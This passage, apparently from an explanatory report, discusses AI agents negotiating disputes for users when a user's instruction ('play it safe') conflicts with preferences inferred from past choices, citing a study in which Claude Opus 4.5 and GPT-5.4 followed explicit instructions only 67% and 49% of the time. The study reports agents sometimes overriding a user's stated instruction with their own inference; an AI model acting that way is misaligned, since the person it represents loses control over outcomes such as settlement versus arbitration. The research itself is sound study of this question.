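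Instructions can also conflict with what the agent has learned from the user's behaviour. The user in the kitchen dispute might write "play it safe" after refusing several settlements that mentioned losses. Ellis and Huang gave agents a person's instructions and past choices in cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. The same user could therefore get a settlement from one company's agent and an arbitration hearing from another's.
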